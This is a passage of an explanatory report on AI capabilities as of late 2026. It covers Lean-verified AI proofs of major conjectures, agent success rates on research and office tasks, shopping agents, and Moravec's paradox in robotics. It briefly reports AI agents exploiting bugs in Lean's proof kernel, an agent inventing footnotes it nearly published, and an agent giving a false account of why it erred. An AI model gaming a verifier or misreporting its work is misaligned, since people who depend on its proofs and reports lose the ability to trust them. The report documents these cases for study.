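Buzzard recommends asking whether the Lean statement matches the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. About 290 of the results in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code. In about 38 of those cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

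Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines long but passed all four tests within about a day, as the Lean and Mathlib communities explain in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

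The extra checkers were necessary because AI agents had become good at finding bugs in the kernel. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof of its own consistency. Claude wrote both the checker and its consistency proof under close human supervision. The official kernel checked that consistency proof, and independent checkers accepted Alpöge's proof as well as con-leche. Without these other checks, it would be worrying that Claude had written the program checking a proof it had helped to find. Breitner (2026), who supervised the work, writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

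### Why this item fell early

A mathematician can use a system that is usually wrong if there is a good way to check its answers. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 problems and got results on 372, and that the model fully solved 63% of those, for an overall success rate of about 6%. A robot that emptied the dishwasher at that success rate would be useless, but this model made October 2026 one of the most productive months in the history of mathematics.

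Failed attempts are also cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result used $100 to $1,000 worth of computing. If failures cost as much as successes, each full solution cost about $1,700 to $17,000, including the failed attempts. Developers can also train models on problems whose solutions a computer can check, as they do with programming, so an expert doesn't have to mark each attempt.

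Two claimed proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis, both released on 20 November, show how much difference the checker makes. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts that Alpöge released one and the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted the other, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had not used AI. Another mathematician had been reading Masullo's draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to identify problems in it. By the next day, mathematicians were certain of Alpöge's proof, although no one had read it.

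Lean can't be the whole explanation. People checked the unit distance proof by reading it, and Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for only 42% of the October results. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the October proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Even without Lean, a proof is easier to check than most work, because everything the checker needs is on the page.

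### What mathematicians still find lacking

Buckmaster called the events around Navier–Stokes a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) quote him in *After Math* and ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as people say it solved chess. Unlike chess players, for whom the rules determine what counts as winning, mathematicians also have to decide what is worth proving.

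Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the First Proof team, told Johnson that mathematicians do more than try to prove ready-made conjectures. They also have to find questions worth pursuing. A geologist could ask what the average colour of a rock on Earth is, she said, but that probably isn't an interesting question. Sébastien Bubeck, who works at OpenAI, said that its models lack broader agendas and don't understand why they are working on a problem.

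Both were speaking in June, but the later results don't refute what they said. People chose the famous open problems, so solving one doesn't show that an AI system can choose good problems itself. A better test would be to have AI propose problems and check some years later which ones mathematicians had taken up.

The complaint about exposition is better supported. The mathematician Martin Hairer told Johnson that AI proofs take a lot of effort to check and that the models don't write "in an honest way". Alpöge tried to write out the Riemann proof, but the result ran to more than 250,000 pages. He called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as quoted in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

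Even when there is a readable paper, the Lean proof may not support it. Torres summarizes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The theorem is still true, but readers can't assume that the computer has checked the written explanation of why.

Mathematicians often value a problem mainly for the methods they develop while solving it. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem would hardly change weather forecasting, since engineers already know how well their fluid simulations work. He worried that a solution mostly generated by AI could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

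AI can also contribute to proofs that people can read. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three results announced on 20 November by how well people had digested them. A proof about another set of fluid equations came first. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written it in readable form with heavy AI assistance. A stronger Navier–Stokes result came second; its general strategy was clear, but the paper still needed proper writing. The Riemann proof came last. All three had expert human authors, so they don't show that AI can write well on its own. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI has promised better exposition in future releases.

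Whether AI can build new theory is harder to judge. In most of the evidence so far, models extend existing methods or combine them in unexpected ways. OpenAI's October paper on the primes introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The unit distance proof may lead to further discoveries. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who co-wrote the companion paper, asked himself whether the proof had taught people something new about the problem and answered with "a moderated yes". He expected number theorists to try similar methods on other questions in geometry.

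AI systems already write many definitions, which theories are built from. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages. About 5,600 lines of definitions are crucial to the theorem's statement, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. These definitions describe objects that people had already invented. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support putting mathematics into Lean on a large scale but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

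The best candidate for new theory is the Riemann proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities refer to its "new ideas", and Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of modern work in several areas of number theory. Nobody yet knows how many of the ideas are new, or which came from Claude and which from Alpöge. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas from the code will take years.

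## Which tasks done at a computer still go wrong?

Failed attempts are a bigger problem in much of the work people do at a computer than in mathematics. An agent that orders groceries or edits a company's website can cause trouble before anyone notices a mistake, and competent people may disagree about whether a report or a piece of advice is good.

### Two official inventories

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., February 2026) lists five tasks that most experts agree general-purpose AI can perform and five that it cannot. The first group includes holding a fluent conversation in many languages, writing code for narrow jobs and solving exam-style science problems at graduate level. The second includes carrying out a project lasting several days on its own and writing text that is very reliably free of false statements.

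A second inventory is *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI. AISI staff asked experts what language models still needed before AI could automate most cognitive labour. They mainly interviewed people who think scaling up language models will be enough, so people with more basic doubts about the technology had little input. The page is undated, but AISI evidently wrote it before the mathematical results of 2026.

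| Weakness | Who listed it | Change by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that need original insight | Both | Largely gone in mathematics, disputed elsewhere |
| Projects that take a long time | Both | Much smaller where success is easy to check |
| False statements | Both | Still present |
| Household work by robots | Bengio and colleagues | Smaller for laundry |
| Languages with little text online | Bengio and colleagues | Unclear |
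| Work that is hard to check | AISI | Still present |
| Messy, unpredictable surroundings | AISI | Still present |
| Learning on the job | AISI | Unclear |

The entry on original insight was the first to go out of date. Most of the experts AISI interviewed considered the lack of original insight a major shortcoming, and agents built to write scientific papers had mostly recycled existing ideas or pursued uninteresting ones. Three months after Bengio and colleagues published their table, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. There is less evidence from the other sciences, where new ideas usually have to be confirmed by experiment.

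Long projects have also become much less of a problem, at least in software. Bengio and colleagues relied on measurements from 2025, when the best agents succeeded half the time on programming tasks that take a person just over two hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that by November 2026 public models could succeed half the time on tasks of up to 27 hours. These tasks came from a new, harder set with checkable answers.

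False statements are harder to judge because they have more than one cause. AISI notes that a model may state something false because its training rewarded confident claims. If a test gives a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", a model scores higher by guessing. Developers could reduce these errors by changing the reward, without making the model more knowledgeable.

Researchers have measured a large language gap. Bengio and colleagues cite one study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. Newer models probably do better on both, but developers still have far less text to train on in Amharic than in English.

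AISI's main example of AI struggling in messy surroundings is Project Vend, in which Anthropic put Claude in charge of a vending machine and Claude failed to make a profit. Bengio and colleagues mention that even a pop-up advertisement could derail an agent's entire task.

### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents complete the jobs the company's own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) sets out the main figures. In October, agents working without human help finished an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

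The kind of work made a bigger difference than its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing serving code, which runs finished models for users. Monitoring is probably easier because the agent mostly has to notice when the numbers look wrong. Serving code has to fit into a large existing system and run fast without changing the model's outputs.

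All these percentages depend on which tasks the researchers hand over, and OpenAI cautioned that its staff may have changed what they delegate. A researcher who learns that agents are bad at serving code can stop asking for it, which raises the overall success rate even if the agents are no better. The bias could also go the other way, since people tend to give harder work to an agent they have come to trust.

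An agent that can't finish a task alone may still be useful if someone steps in. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks of the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. This helps explain why the researchers value agents that often fall short. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would, in a hypothetical trade, give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents.

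In interviews, researchers still complained about "AI slop" and about the agents' judgment of what is worth trying. They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, came from people, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in coming up with ideas.

### Twelve thousand pieces of office work

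OpenAI's researchers are expert users with access to the best models. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT tested AI on a much wider range of jobs. They started from O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of what workers do in each occupation, and used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They collected 12,078 written examples of 6,648 tasks, and five models from a pool of 41 attempted each example.

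People with experience of the work then rated every answer from 1 to 9, based on how they thought a manager would view it. A score of 4 to 6 meant the answer was useful but needed editing. A 7 meant the manager could use it as it was, though it was only minimally sufficient. An 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's answer, and a 9 meant it was better.

Across all models and examples in the July version, 60% of the answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. About half were therefore at least as good as an average worker's, and only about 10% scored exactly 7, or minimally sufficient. The larger problem is the 40% that scored below 7, which someone would have had to edit or redo. These figures don't support Fortune's April headline, about an earlier version, that AI is "just 'minimally sufficient'" most of the time.

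The 60% is also an average over all the models tested, including small ones, and even the newest dates from the third quarter of 2025. By then, the best models had reached about 70% on tasks that take a person an hour and a half, up from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024. If that pace continued, they would produce usable answers to 88–97% of these tasks by 2030, which Mertens and colleagues regard as an upper bound.

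Success varied by field, from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. The study left out purely physical work, so the repair tasks were ones such as writing up a fault rather than fixing it.

The design probably overstates the models' ability in two ways. Each model received a written description of the task, so somebody had already worked out what the task was and what the model needed to know. The raters also judged only the text, so a rater may well give an 8 to a memo with a false figure that the manager would discover later.

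### One researcher's own job

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a smaller trial that used real work. An Epoch researcher chose three tasks that staff there had done and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get an agent to do each one. An attempt counted as a success if the researcher would have been willing to use the result.

The first job was to rebuild a web page where visitors can experiment with an economic model that has more than forty parameters. The agent, Claude Code, had the research paper, the original page and a description of the graphs. Its page worked, but many of the predictions were very different from the original model's, and a feature for comparing settings was missing. Someone who had never seen the original might not have noticed anything wrong.

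The second was to write a newsletter article about a survey, using data the researcher supplied. Claude Opus 4.5 left out graphs, links and some of the survey questions. It also explained one result with reasons the data didn't support. The researcher gave it about forty comments over two rounds. The revised versions had graphs and links but also new mistakes, and the researcher concluded that it would be better to start from scratch.

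The third was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to the newsletter service Substack, which takes the researcher about two hours. Claude, controlling a web browser, could not copy the whole text at once and read it screenshot by screenshot instead. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to Substack but invented the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the post, with the invented footnotes, to more than ten thousand subscribers.

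In February the researcher gave AI a 10% chance of doing the first and third jobs on the first try by the end of 2026, and a 5% chance for the article. For the web page, the researcher assumed that agents would manage software tasks that take about a day by December, and they have done better than that. Even in February, a user who put in more than an hour might have got better results.

These failures occurred when models were already matching industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from many occupations. The researcher attributes the difference to the need for benchmarks to be quick to run and mark, which favours tasks with clear instructions and a definite end. Much of the difficulty in the newsletter job came from details that a test-writer would have removed.

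### The rest of the quiz

Apart from proving a theorem, six items on the Simon Fraser quiz are mostly mental work. The table adds the textbook exercise's funny story.

| Task | Simon Fraser University, 2019 | December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a week's groceries online | Yes | Yes, with supervision | Agents can fill a basket but have trouble paying and sometimes add things |
| Play a decent game of bridge | Yes | Yes | Programs could already do this in 2010 |
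| Design and execute a molecular biology research programme | Maybe | Not alone | Agents made a disputed discovery by searching databases |
| Give competent legal advice in a specialized area | Yes | Often, but not reliably | About half of the legal answers in the MIT study needed no editing |
| Interpret from English to Swedish in real time | Yes | Yes | The item sets no standard of accuracy, and Swedish is well supplied with text |
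| Converse successfully for an hour | No | Yes | Experts now list fluent conversation among the things AI can do |
| Write an intentionally funny story | Not asked | Yes, by a modest standard | Chatbots write comic stories on request |

AI can nearly order groceries. *ChatGPT and Claude can now order groceries for you* (Schwartz, June 2026) reported that both chatbots chose the right items on the delivery service Instacart but that checkout was a weak point. *伯恩斯坦：AI购物真能自己下单吗？* (Sina, June 2026) described a stricter test by the research firm Bernstein, in which none of five assistants could buy a carton of milk. Payment was the main obstacle. The assistants may have lacked permission as much as skill, since a shop or a bank can refuse to let software pay.

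When Visa tested AI agents on purchases such as televisions and laptops, the agents failed nearly half the time, according to *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026). A grocery order has cheaper items but many more of them, so agents' failure rate on grocery orders could be higher or lower.

AI shopping agents find it harder to choose items when the customer's instructions leave something out. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a simulation in which two McGill University researchers tested eight language models. The models were less likely to pick the lowest unit price when the instruction was vague and looking up product details carried an artificial cost. A person asked to buy good-value rice would probably know to compare the price per kilo.

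Some mistakes have no obvious cause. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes an investor named Matt Smith, who in November received 72 eggs that he hadn't asked for. His agent had put four cartons of 18 in the basket, and Smith had checked out without noticing them. When he asked why, the agent suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of his shopping list, but the list had no such line. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that an agent can be wrong about why it made a mistake.

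The evidence for the molecular biology item is the most contested. In September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought a more likely explanation was that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them.

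Whoever is right, the agents only searched existing data, which is not the task in the quiz. By early October nobody knew what the enzyme system was for. Finding out requires choosing experiments, carrying them out and changing the plan when the results are surprising. AI can help with all the planning, but a technician or a laboratory robot still has to do the experiments.

Whether AI legal advice goes wrong depends on whether someone corrects the roughly half of answers that need editing. A lawyer can do this, but a client who asks a chatbot directly may not know whether the answer needs correcting. Lawyers don't always check either. Fortune mentions a firm that apologized after a bankruptcy filing contained citations that AI had made up.

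The two language items are easier to judge. Machines could already interpret between English and Swedish in 2019, though the same task with Amharic would be harder. An hour's conversation is about 9,000 words, which a current model can easily process at once. The conversation item doesn't require the machine to pass for a person, and many people already choose to talk to chatbots for that long.

The word "intentionally" matters in the funny-story task, as worded in AIMA-exercises' *Exercise 1.18*, because early story programs were often funny by accident. In a story by the 1970s program Tale-Spin, an ant fell into a river and gravity drowned. The quiz in University of Washington's *cse473sp19 Introduction* (2019) ends with the funny-story task, and the next slide is titled "Unintentionally Funny". A chatbot that writes a comic story on request does so intentionally in the ordinary sense of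 the word. The task can have no answer key, because how funny the story is depends on the reader.

### What the failures have in common

Long projects cause trouble mainly when one mistake can spoil the whole job, as with the 40 items in the dishwasher, because success then falls steeply as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues found a much smaller decline, with a success rate only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks that took people ten times as long. Many office tasks probably take a long time because they involve a lot of reading and writing, and an error in one paragraph needn't spoil the next.

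In other work an error does spread. OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts in October because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that relied on it. An agent can still finish a job correctly if it catches such errors early. Suppose a job has 30 steps and the agent has a 5% chance of making a serious mistake at each step. It finishes the job correctly about 21% of the time if it repairs none of its mistakes, and about 74% of the time if it repairs four out of five. Bengio and colleagues listed recovery from basic errors among the things AI still struggled with in longer workflows.

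Agents also fail when context is left unstated, because they do a reasonable job of the wrong task. Epoch's researcher needed forty comments partly because the agent didn't know how the newsletter usually explained its terms. A new colleague would need some of the same comments, but probably only once. Some of the experts AISI interviewed thought AI could not automate most cognitive labour until models could keep learning after release, as people do at work. For now, an agent depends on whatever context its user or scaffold has written down for it.

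The other problems are worse when work is hard to check, because developers have a harder time rewarding good work in training and the agent gets less feedback as it works. A coding agent can run its program, see an error message and try again, but an agent writing an article gets no such feedback until an editor reads it. Software can be hard to check too. Claude Code could tell that its economic web page ran, but that didn't show whether the numbers on it were right.

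## Why do machines fail at easy things and succeed at hard ones?

In the year that AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, no company showed a robot emptying a full dishwasher and putting everything away. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this kind of mismatch in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily reach "adult level performance on intelligence tests or playing checkers", but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was "difficult or impossible". The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes the passage in his January 2026 essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*.

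People now call this Moravec's paradox and usually state it more broadly, as the idea that what people find easy is often hard for machines, and what people find hard is often easy for them. Moravec's original sentence is now only partly accurate. Computers have become good at much of perception, and robots can run, but robots still have trouble handling objects, a skill his sentence doesn't mention.

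### Moravec's explanation

Moravec knew the problem first hand from the Stanford Cart, a robot he described in *Robots That Rove* (1984). It crossed a cluttered room one metre at a time, computing for about 15 minutes before each move. The crossing took about five hours, as long as the batteries lasted. In his 1991 essay *The Universal Robot*, he recalled that the reasoning programs of the early 1970s worked about as well as college freshmen, while the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks and often failed completely.

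Hans Moravec used evolution to explain this. The parts of the brain that see and move evolved over a billion years, whereas abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. He called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought". People find it harder than seeing because they evolved the ability much more recently and are not as good at it. Engineers have to match what evolution achieved, so the oldest skills should take them longest to copy.

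Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, tried to fix two weaknesses in this account. One is that genes can't store skills in detail. Erdil estimates that the brain's connections hold about 100 terabytes of information and the genome about 400 megabytes, or 250,000 times less. Evolution must therefore have improved how the brain learns, and each person still has to learn to see and grasp.

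The other weakness is that some old skills are still poorly developed. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet people exchange information much more slowly than computers do. Erdil answers that evolution improves a skill only if the improvement brings a large advantage, and an animal gains little from communicating well when its companions communicate badly.

Erdil also argues that the pattern surprises people because they judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else. Seeing and walking look easy because evolution has made nearly everyone good at them. Mathematics looks hard because one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another. As a rough rule for forecasting, Erdil suggests that AI will do a task sooner if there is a bigger gap between typical and top performers with equal training.

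### Explanations that don't need evolution

Physical Intelligence attributes the paradox to a shortage of data. Language models learned from the web, but nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan, because readers already know how and nobody could put the movements into words. Written instructions don't get a violin student very far either. If this explanation is right, robots should be able to learn almost any physical skill once someone has recorded enough examples.

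According to The Robot Report, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg has described a "100,000-year data gap" between robots and chatbots. A person would need roughly that long to read the text that a large language model learns from. If robots needed as much experience, 10,000 of them recording day and night would take ten years to collect it.

A machine can learn without recorded examples if it can practise easily and have each attempt scored. Chess programs improved this way, and proof checkers let AI practise mathematics. Narayanan suggests that legal reasoning is harder for AI because nothing can instantly and accurately judge millions of legal arguments. Robots can practise in simulators, but according to Scientific American, they can fail in reality at tasks that are easy in a simulator because of friction, soft materials or odd lighting. On this view, we should expect AI to master the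 tasks that computers can simulate and score first, whether or not they are physical.

Another explanation is that touching things is harder than moving around them. As timyc points out in *What Humanoid Robots Can't Grasp*, a robot has sensors in its own joints but none inside the objects it picks up. Their surfaces may be slippery, and the water in a bottle shifts as the robot lifts it. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* similarly argues that dancing is simpler than most tasks because the robot hardly has to predict how the outside world will react. An error of a centimetre doesn't matter when a robot crosses a room, but it can knock over a wine glass. Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades, traces the problem back to Heinrich Ernst's work in 1961.

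Robots may also fail at easy tasks because their hands are poor. Newman (2026) notes in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a human hand can move in about two dozen independent ways and has around 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands can move in 27 ways, and some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into one fingertip, but those sensors don't survive heavy use. No robot hand combines the flexibility, sensitivity, strength and durability of a human one. Still, robots have spread peanut butter and turned socks inside out with simple pincers and no sense of touch, so poor hands probably explain fewer of the failures than they seem to.

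Newman's list includes many problems besides hands. A household robot has to pick out an object in a cluttered scene, work out how to reach a spice bottle at the back of the shelf, and change its plan when a bolt sticks or a child runs into the kitchen. It also has to know where the household keeps things and how people like their food. Office agents also fail because they lack this kind of context. If a kitchen robot has to solve all these problems at once, it could take a long time to develop even if none of them is exceptionally hard.

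The explanations disagree most about physical tasks that involve little handling. The table shows roughly what each would lead an engineer to expect.

| Explanation | Running | Table tennis | City driving | Supermarket shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution perfected the skill | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Nobody has recorded enough examples | Hard | Hard | Hard until companies record driving | Hard |
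| Practice is slow or hard to score | Easy | Easy | Fairly easy | Hard |
| Contact with objects is unpredictable | Easy | Fairly easy | Easy | Hard |
| Hands lack touch and strength | Easy | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| *Position in December 2026* | *Done* | *Done* | *Done, with restrictions* | *Not shown* |

Running is a problem for the evolutionary explanation. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) reports that the robot Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record, while no robot could reliably handle the whole laundry process. Animals were running long before primates had hands, so if older skills were harder for machines, robots should have managed laundry first.

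### Table tennis

Robots could already play "a decent game of table tennis", the quiz's standard, in 2019, and they now play far better. In April 2025 Ace, a Sony AI robot, won three of five matches against players who had more than ten years' experience and trained about 20 hours a week, according to heise's *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players*. Ace could not yet beat professionals.

Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that the following spring, between February and April, its table tennis robot, Ace, won matches against seven of the eight professionals it faced. One of them was Miu Hirano, a former world number five. Hirano thought Ace could reach the top ten among women but only about 50th place among men, whose stronger serves and shots could break through its defence. The results fit that view. Ace won at least three-quarters of its matches against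 each of the women, but its record against the four men ranged from losing every match to winning every match. Ace also can't match the heaviest spin professionals produce.

Ace's neural network learned to rally by trial and error in a simulator, with rewards for good play, rather than from text. The simulator needed only three physical models, for the ball's flight, its bounce on the table and its contact with the racket. Sony's engineers corrected these models with data from real matches. Table tennis suits this method because every ball is the same, contact is brief and the rules decide who won the point. A simulator for unloading dishwashers would have to include plates and cupboards of many different shapes.

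Moravec's explanation fits table tennis poorly, because following and hitting a fast ball depends on the eyes and muscles he thought would be hardest for machines to match. Erdil's version fits better, because players differ greatly in skill.

### City streets and supermarket aisles

In 2019 the quiz answer for driving safely along Hastings Street was "maybe". For busy city streets in general the answer is now yes, though Hastings Street itself is in Canada and the evidence comes from US cities. By November 2026 Waymo's driverless taxis were operating in 15 of them (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week by March 2026 (Oh, *Waymos now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). State data show more than 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September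 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

Waymo's self-driving cars currently have trouble on freeways, which many people find simpler than city streets because they have no crossings or pedestrians. California barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November, after three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no cars collided at the construction site. The company then stopped freeway driving nationwide, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. A construction closure changes the road overnight, and a car has less time to react at freeway speed.

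Robots could not do a week's shopping in an ordinary supermarket by themselves in 2019, and nobody appears to have shown one doing it since. In 2010, Russell and Norvig gave crowds, the variety of objects and soft vegetables as the reasons. Robotaxis now drive among pedestrians, and computers recognise objects much better than they did then. The remaining difficulties are taking one item from a crowded shelf without disturbing the others, rejecting rotten tomatoes and handling good ones without crushing them. Demand is also weak, because a shop can deliver an online order without sending a robot down the aisles, so the lack of a demonstration may partly reflect a lack of interest.

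### Why robotaxis came before kitchen robots

Robotaxis arrived before kitchen robots, even though a robotaxi can kill someone and a kitchen robot will mostly break plates. The two jobs differ much more in what the machine has to touch. A car should touch nothing except the road, and software controls it through the steering, accelerator and brakes. A kitchen robot has to touch everything it works on, with two arms and at least two sets of fingers. Roads also have lanes, signs and traffic rules, while every household arranges its cupboards differently.

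Driving is easier to record, too. By the end of 2025 Waymo's cars had covered 171 million miles, or about 780 years of driving at 25 miles an hour. That is less than 1% of Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap, though Waymo's total experience is larger because it also relied on simulation and earlier tests. A robot may need far less than 100,000 years of experience to do one kind of job well.

A robotaxi also earns more than a household robot. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, puts Waymo's fleet at 4,488 vehicles in November and quotes the company's figure of over half a million trips a week, which is about 16 paid trips per car per day. A robot that unloads the dishwasher saves one household a few minutes a day, so it has to be cheap or do many other chores. Waymo also had a head start, because it began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, long before robot foundation models existed.

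### Is the paradox a selection effect?

All these explanations assume a pattern exists. Narayanan argues that nobody has tested whether it does. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing noughts and crosses or judging how bright a picture is, and nobody finds them worth discussing. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or stock prices. People who talk about the paradox notice only the tasks on which people and machines differ.

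This kind of selection effect can create the paradox even when no real pattern exists. Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Difficulty for people then gives no information about difficulty for machines. But if people ignore the 200 tasks on which the two agree, every remaining task is easy for one and hard for the other, so the paradox seems to hold without exception.

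An earlier forum post, *Moravec's Paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, makes the same objection but still treats the paradox as a useful observation. It gives protein folding as an example of a problem that is hard for both humans and machines. DeepMind's AlphaFold now predicts the structures of most proteins well, which shows that a task can move from one group to another.

The Simon Fraser quiz provides a small test, because its authors included tasks of all four kinds.

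| | AI can do it | AI can't yet do it reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Most adults can do it | Table tennis, both drives, online groceries, an hour's conversation | Supermarket shopping, unloading the dishwasher |
| It takes special training | Bridge, new theorems, interpreting into Swedish | Legal advice, molecular biology, surgery |

AI can do five of the quiz's seven tasks that most adults can do, and three of the six that take special training. If the paradox held for the quiz, the second share should be higher. But the three driving and table tennis tasks in the first group also take practice. If they are moved to the second group, AI can do two of four tasks in the first and six of nine in the second, so the second share is higher. With so few tasks, the result depends on which group those three are in.

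A proper test would plot difficulty for people against difficulty for AI over a broad sample of tasks, as Narayanan suggests. The sample should include physical work and come from a catalogue made for some other purpose, such as the US Labor Department's list of what workers do. Researchers could measure difficulty for people by the training time each task requires.

Finding out which explanation is right takes experiments that change one thing at a time, because even a clear pattern would not be enough. Sunday's pretraining experiment comes close, since more pretraining data alone was enough to make folding reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Folding involves constant contact with a material that changes shape, so that contact did not prevent reliable folding once the model had enough data. Teleoperation can test the hardware explanation in a similar way, by having a person control the same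 robot hands.

### Has the paradox predicted anything?

Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox has no predictive power, and his best example is computer vision. People used to cite vision as easy for humans and hard for machines. Around 2012, neural networks running on graphics chips suddenly became much better at recognising objects, and people stopped using the example. The main ideas behind those networks dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared. Vision also evolved long before language, yet computer vision improved about ten years before chatbots could hold a fluent conversation. Labelled photographs were plentiful on the web, so the data explanation fits this order better than the evolutionary one.

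Broad forecasts based on Moravec's paradox have done better. In 1994 the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that stock analysts and petrochemical engineers were in danger of being replaced, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks were safe for decades. He was right about the cooks, but his examples of what makes a four-year-old's mind hard to copy included recognising a face and answering a question, which software now does routinely. Wei (2014), in *Moravec's Paradox and self-driving cars*, quoted him when discussing the problems facing Google's cars, which later became Waymo's.

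Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, expected that computing would automate most information work and leave construction, repair, cleaning and transport to people. Twenty-six years later that is still mostly true, though driverless cars have begun to take over some transport.

In December 2024, Erdil forecast that software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and research would be among the first tasks AI automated, and that the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would take longer. That order has held so far, but this supports the paradox only modestly, because models were already improving quickly at mathematics and programming, and anyone who extended the trend would have made the same forecast.

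Predicting which task machines will learn to do next is harder. On the 2019 quiz, the answer was a plain no for three tasks: shopping at Nester's, conversing for an hour and unloading a dishwasher. All three are easy for people, as the paradox would suggest, but the paradox gave no reason to expect machines to do one before the others. Conversation came first, which could have been predicted from Moravec's evolutionary explanation, since language is a recent skill, or from the data explanation, since the web is full of text.

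The two explanations lead to different predictions about which tasks machines will learn next. Unloading a dishwasher and shopping at Nester's both depend on seeing and grasping, so the evolutionary explanation gives no reason to expect one before the other. But companies are paying people to record housework, and nobody appears to be collecting recordings of supermarket trips on that scale. If data matters most, machines should learn to unload a dishwasher first.

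## How well have dated lists forecast progress?

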